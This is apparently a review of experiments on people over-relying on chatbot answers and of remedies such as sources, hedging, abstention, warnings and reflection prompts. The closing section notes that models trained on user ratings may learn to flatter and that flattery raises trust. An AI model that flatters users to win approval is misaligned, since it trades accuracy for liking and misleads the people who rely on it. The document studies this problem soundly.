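Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, tested a friendly tone separately from agreement. They asked 199 people six multiple-choice questions, each with a chatbot's answer already on the screen. The answer was right for three questions, chosen at random, and wrong for the other three. Some participants had a neutral chatbot, while others had a warm one that gave the same answers but began with "Amazing question!", added emojis and offered to explore the topic further.

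With the warm chatbot, the odds that a participant agreed with a wrong answer were about twice as high (for example, a 67% chance instead of 50%). The odds of agreeing with a right answer rose almost as much, but that result narrowly missed statistical significance, as did the result for all answers together. When the chatbot was wrong, participants with the warm version were not significantly less accurate. Yazan and colleagues conclude that warmth increases over-reliance, but it may just make people more inclined to agree, whether or not the answer is right.

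The review *Why we believe chatbots* describes how people apply the habits of human conversation to computers, and so treat politeness and quick, coherent replies as signs of competence. Other cues raise confidence in a similar way. Steyvers and colleagues found that longer explanations made readers more confident. People also preferred an extroverted financial adviser that helped them less, and customers were more willing to follow advice when a banker was involved, even though the advice was no more accurate.

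### Spoken answers

Voice assistants add a human-sounding voice and make it harder to go back over an answer. *Conversational presentation mode increases credibility judgements during information search with ChatGPT* compared a voice assistant, a chatbot that presented text as a conversation, and an ordinary online encyclopedia. People found information from the voice assistant and the chatbot more credible than the encyclopedia's, and were worse at telling whether it was accurate. When asked about the three applications in general, however, they rated the encyclopedia as the most trustworthy, so, as with written chatbots, general doubts did not stop them from believing particular answers.

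The chatbot had this effect without a voice, so the conversational form must explain some of it, but speech may make it worse. The University of Tübingen describes research in which people noticed contradictions less often when they heard them than when they read them. In one example, a sentence said that about 80% of people with a condition lacked its typical symptoms, which contradicted an earlier sentence. Listeners have to remember the earlier sentence because they can't look back at it.

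In *Believing Anthropomorphism* (2024), people rated a system's information as more accurate when they both heard and read it than when they only read it. They could reread the text in both cases, so difficulty in looking back can't be the only reason people find spoken answers more credible. The voice itself seems to have added credibility. Having the system call itself "I" instead of "the system" also raised accuracy ratings, but only in one of the contexts tested.

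Kang and Rau (2025), in *Measuring Users' Trust in VIA Responses*, studied 300 people, split equally among children aged 6 to 11, adults aged 22 to 59 and adults aged 66 to 79. The voice assistant's replies came in seven forms that combined pictures, text and links. The 22-to-59 group generally trusted the replies highly. The experiment didn't test whether pictures or links help people notice wrong answers.

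### Web search beside the chatbot

The simplest remedy for over-reliance is to make answers easy to check. Participants in Yazan's study could click a button beside the chatbot to open Google results for the question, and they could also use any other source. A browser extension recorded which pages they visited, which is more reliable than asking them whether they checked.

Most participants checked either every answer or none. Of the 199, 82 opened ordinary websites for all six questions and 63 never opened one. People were no more likely to open a website when the chatbot's answer was wrong than when it was right, but those who trusted chatbots less were more likely to check. Access to search therefore helped people who were already suspicious to check the answers, but didn't prompt the others to do so.

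Checking did not clearly help those who did it, either. People who visited a larger number of ordinary websites were no more accurate, though people who consulted other AI tools were more accurate. The choice of questions may explain this. The researchers had looked for questions on which online sources conflict, and used the most common misleading search result as the chatbot's wrong answer. One question was which single man-eating animal had killed the most people. The right answer was a tigress from Champawat, but the chatbot answered with the *Anopheles* mosquito, which is a group of species rather than a single animal. A search would be more likely to give a clear answer to a simpler question, such as a bank's opening hours.

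Yazan and colleagues conclude that over-reliance persists when people can use search. But every participant could use it, so the experiment can't show whether, or by how much, search reduced over-reliance. The researchers also excluded anyone who agreed with the chatbot on all six questions and finished the survey in under five minutes. They did this to remove people who weren't trying, but may also have removed some of the most over-reliant participants.

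In an experiment by Kim and colleagues (2024), participants answered medical questions with or without AI and could consult other sources. Web search reduced blind agreement with the AI and made people more accurate, but overall they were still less accurate than people without AI.

### Evidence for each claim

A chatbot could show the evidence next to each claim. In *PaperTrail*, Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026) built a tool that splits an AI's answer into claims and matches each to passages in the source papers. It marks unsupported claims and points out claims in the papers that the answer left out.

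In a test of PaperTrail, 26 scientists and engineers from NASA each edited two AI-written drafts of about 300 words on research about Mars exploration, one with PaperTrail and one with ordinary source citations. They trusted the AI less with PaperTrail (3.68 out of 7, compared with 4.22) but kept about as much of its text. On a scale from 0 for a complete rewrite to 1 for no changes, ignoring common words such as "the", the edited drafts scored 0.75 with PaperTrail and 0.73 without.

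Martin-Boyle and colleagues describe this as a gap between trust and behaviour. The instructions suggested about 20 minutes for each task, so participants may have been too busy learning the tool to do much editing. The score is also a poor measure of over-reliance, because someone who checked every claim, found them all sound and changed nothing would score 1, the same as someone who never checked. Nobody counted the errors left in the final texts, so the trial can't show whether the tool helped people catch them.

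Ordinary source links may be more useful than this result suggests. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports a study in which people thought aloud while using ChatGPT, followed by a controlled experiment on how explanations, sources and statements that contradicted each other affected reliance on its answers. According to Martin-Boyle and colleagues' summary, explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, while sources reduced reliance on wrong answers and supported appropriate reliance on right ones.

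This benefit depends on the links being good and on people using them. Only about 1% of the ordinary web pages that Yazan's participants visited came from links the chatbot supplied. If most people see a link but don't open it, a chatbot that attached irrelevant sources to wrong answers could undo the benefit.

### Hedged answers and withheld answers

Hedging helps people choose which answers to check, but only if the chatbot hedges more often when it is wrong. Suppose 20 of its 100 answers are wrong. If it hedges on all 100, one in five of the answers a person checks will be wrong on average, the same as if it had never hedged. If it hedges on 15 of the wrong answers and 15 of the right ones, half of the hedged answers are wrong, and checking those 30 would catch three-quarters of the errors.

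Kim and colleagues also tested hedging in their experiment and found that phrases such as "I'm not sure, but" can reduce over-reliance. Li, Song and colleagues found a similar effect with a tutor that always hedged. Steyvers and colleagues matched the wording to the model's confidence, which helped readers tell right answers from wrong ones.

A chatbot can also decline to answer when it is unsure, which removes some wrong answers. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) tested how abstaining affects people's response to the advice the AI does give. They used a judge-advisor design and analysed data from 455 people, who each made eight decisions about matters such as credit cards, debts and retirement. Participants never learned whether they or the AI had been right.

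One group got AI advice on every decision. The other group got instructions saying that the AI would give advice only when it judged this beneficial, and then saw "No advice available" on two of the middle four decisions. Both groups got advice on the last two decisions, and the researchers measured how often people switched to the option the AI recommended.

| | Advice every time | Advice sometimes withheld |
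|---|---|---|
| People who rated their financial skills highly | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Everyone else | 73.4% | 68.1% |

Abstention made the 115 people who rated their skills highest more willing to take advice. Everyone else seemed to become slightly less willing, though that fall could easily be due to chance. The effects on the two groups differed significantly. The people with the highest self-ratings were not necessarily experts, and the accuracy of people's first choices did not predict how abstention affected them.

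Wolczynski and colleagues think that constant advice tires confident people because they have to weigh each recommendation against their own view. Confident participants reported less mental effort when the AI sometimes gave no advice. But lower effort explained only an estimated 2.3 percentage points of the 15-point difference in the table. The researchers also measured effort after the decisions, so they can't establish that it caused the difference.

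The experiment shows that abstention can reduce under-reliance in confident people. Because all the advice was sound, it did not test whether abstention would lead them to accept more wrong advice. The AI also withheld advice at random, so a lack of advice did not indicate which answers were doubtful. A chatbot that declined to answer only when it was likely to be wrong might affect people differently.

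### Warnings and disclaimers

Many chatbots display a general warning that they can make mistakes. In *Warning About AI Fallibility Increases Help-Seeking in an Intelligent Tutoring System*, Nagashima, Hladký and Rief tested one on 252 pupils aged 12 and 13 at a school in Tokyo. The pupils practised solving pairs of equations with help from a cartoon fox called Maddox. Some saw a message that Maddox could make mistakes and that they should think critically about its guidance, while the others saw one asking them only to read its guidance carefully.

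Pupils who saw the warning asked Maddox for an average of 1.09 hints per step, compared with 0.75 for those who did not. Error rates and time per step did not differ significantly. It is odd that a warning about an adviser should make people consult it more, but some pupils may have wanted a second hint to check the first, and others may have become less sure of themselves. Maddox's hints were fixed and always correct, so the pupils had no wrong advice to catch. Because of cancelled classes, too many pupils missed the final test for the researchers to report how much the pupils learned.

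The tutor in the university database course made mistakes. The 199 students who completed the assignment first answered a question alone and could then revise their answers with the tutor's help. For some students, every reply ended with a reminder to check its accuracy.

The tutor's help lowered the average score by 0.10 marks out of 1, while students' confidence rose by almost one point out of seven. Scores fell by 0.05 among students who saw the reminders and by 0.14 among those who didn't, a difference that narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.06). Bo and colleagues recommend such disclaimers, which is reasonable because they are easy to add, but the evidence that they work is weak.

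The result also can't show whether the reminders helped students spot bad advice or made them ignore advice in general. Either change would have protected their marks, because the tutor did more harm than good on this question. Students who saw reminders wrote longer messages to the tutor, averaging 26 words compared with 22, perhaps because they gave it more detail or questioned it more closely. The researchers warn that the effect may wear off as people get used to the reminders.

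### Prompts that make people stop and think

Warnings are easy to ignore, so some designs make people answer a question before they can continue. Researchers call these designs cognitive forcing functions. They borrowed the idea from medicine, where a doctor might have to name an alternative diagnosis before settling on a final one.

Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) compared two such prompts in an experiment with 214 people. For each of five writing tasks, an AI produced a plan and then a draft based on it. Three of the plans contained a deliberate error, such as a missing step, which carried over into the draft. One group had to identify the assumptions behind at least one step of the plan. A second had to pick the most critical step and consider what would happen if it changed. A third did both, and a fourth had no prompt. Participants then gave feedback on the AI's work, and the researchers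 checked whether the feedback identified the error.

The assumptions group over-relied least and the what-if group most, a significant difference. But neither group differed significantly from the people who had no prompt, so the experiment did not establish that either prompt was better than none. Under-reliance, which here meant rejecting a sound plan or draft, did not differ significantly between any of the groups.

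A second analysis, which adjusted for differences between people and tasks, appears to contradict the first. It reverses the order of all four groups and puts the assumptions group last, with less than half the no-prompt group's odds of correct feedback. People also did worse on flawed plans in the first analysis but better in the second. These reversals may have occurred because the second analysis counted wrong answers as right ones. If so, its results would favour the assumptions prompt over no prompt, but the published figures aren't enough to confirm this.

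Participants' opinions were a poor guide to which prompts worked. They rated the combination of both prompts as the most helpful, although it did not significantly reduce over-reliance. One of 12 people interviewed separately said that the what-if prompt "interrupted my thought process". Ghosh and colleagues describe earlier research in which people often found the prompts that were most effective at reducing over-reliance frustrating or cumbersome.

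### A short lesson about ChatGPT

Schools could teach pupils about AI's weaknesses before they use it. *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations* (Puppart and Aru, 2025) tested a written lesson on 36 final-year pupils at Estonian high schools. Nineteen read about how ChatGPT works, its limitations and how to use it well, with screenshots of its mistakes. The other 17 read only a general introduction. All the pupils then attempted eight mathematics puzzles, each with an answer suggested by ChatGPT, and four of the suggested answers were wrong.

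Pupils who had the lesson accepted 48.7% of the wrong answers, compared with 55.9% among the other pupils, a difference that could easily be chance. But they also rejected 36.8% of the right answers, compared with 19.1%, and that difference was statistically significant. The lesson seems to have made pupils more suspicious without making them better at finding mistakes.

The procedure may exaggerate the harm. Pupils had to decide whether to use ChatGPT's answer, and if they declined, it disappeared from the list of options. A pupil who declined a correct answer because she wanted to solve the puzzle herself would count as under-relying and could no longer choose that answer.

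The sample was also small, and pupils spent only about four minutes on the lesson. Those who read it did not feel significantly better informed about ChatGPT's limitations than those who read the introduction. Puppart and Aru cite two earlier experiments in which a short text reduced over-reliance on other AI systems, so the result doesn't show that such lessons never work.

More experience with AI may help where a short lesson does not. In Yazan's experiment, people who said they understood chatbots well were more accurate when the chatbot was wrong and not significantly less accurate when it was right. But that knowledge was not assigned as part of the experiment, so these people may have differed from other participants in many other ways.

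### Why caution also costs right answers

Many remedies make people more likely to reject any answer, without helping them see which ones are wrong. In Yazan's results, people who thought a question was hard for the chatbot (one standard deviation above average) had about 2.5 times the odds of answering correctly when the chatbot was wrong, but only about a fifth of the odds when it was right. The pattern was similar in the Estonian experiment, where pupils who thought for longer accepted fewer wrong answers but also rejected more right ones.

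As an assistant gets more accurate, general caution leads people to reject more right answers and protects them from fewer wrong ones. Suppose ChatGPT had been right on 90 puzzles out of 100 instead of half of them, and the Estonian pupils had accepted right and wrong answers at the same rates as they did in the study. Pupils who had the lesson would have accepted about one fewer wrong answer than those who didn't, and rejected 16 more right ones. The lesson could still be worthwhile if a wrong answer did great harm, or if pupils could find the right answer themselves after rejecting ChatGPT's.

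*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* found that people who overrode an AI's advice were more than twice as likely to introduce an error as to correct one. In that experiment, the modest gains from adding explanations came from people following the AI more often.

One way to avoid the trade-off is to treat trusting and distrusting users differently. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) describes an assistant that used a person's current trust to decide what to show them as they answered questions. People with low trust saw an explanation supporting the assistant's answer, and people with high trust saw an argument for a different answer if the model had produced one. Under-reliance fell from 65.1% to 44.4% among people with low trust, and over-reliance fell from 56.4% to 42.4% among those with high trust.

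These improvements are larger than those from most of the other remedies. But the assistant's choice of explanation depended on the person's trust, regardless of whether its answer was right. A trusting person would therefore also see arguments against right answers, and might abandon some of those answers. The assistant would also have to ask users repeatedly how much they trusted it, or estimate their trust from their behaviour.

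Remedies are more likely to avoid the trade-off if they give people information about the particular answer, such as good sources or hedges that match the model's confidence. Feedback on correctness works less directly, and Jones and colleagues found that it can also make people more likely to accept a good adviser's first mistake.

### The cost in time and the incentives of makers

Careful checking uses up much of the time an assistant saves. Suppose someone needs ten minutes to find an answer without AI, one minute to ask a chatbot and six minutes to check its reply. Checking the reply cuts the time saved from nine minutes to three. Yazan and colleagues cite research in which 88% of the statements in conversations about finding information contained something worth checking, and few people could check that many.

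Martin-Boyle and colleagues note that withholding direct answers or marking uncertain words can reduce over-reliance, but often slows users down and does not reliably help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Participants found PaperTrail, the tool they tested, significantly less usable than ordinary citations, though many liked the idea behind it.

Some users don't think they should have to check answers. A student in the database course wanted a guarantee that "any mistakes are on [LLM Tutor] and not on me". Others asked for references to the textbook or a confidence score for each answer, which would make checking quicker but still leave it to students.

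Makers have a commercial reason to avoid some designs that reduce over-reliance, because people trust flattering models more, dislike prompts that interrupt them and get frustrated when a chatbot refuses to answer. Yazan and colleagues cite a comparison of Microsoft's Bing Chat with its ordinary search engine on 24 tasks. People were more satisfied with the chatbot and felt more successful, but they did no better on the tasks. A company that judged its product by satisfaction would choose the chatbot, and might also remove a warning or source display that made people like the product less. Training the model on people's ratings could also teach it to flatter.

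Companies also have commercial reasons to make their assistants accurate. Air Canada had to compensate a customer whom its chatbot misled, and a company that relies on an assistant for its own work will notice some of the mistakes. At least one model, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, usually declines questions it can't answer instead of guessing. Businesses and schools can test an assistant before they buy it, but someone choosing a chatbot at home may have little to go on except whether they liked its answers.
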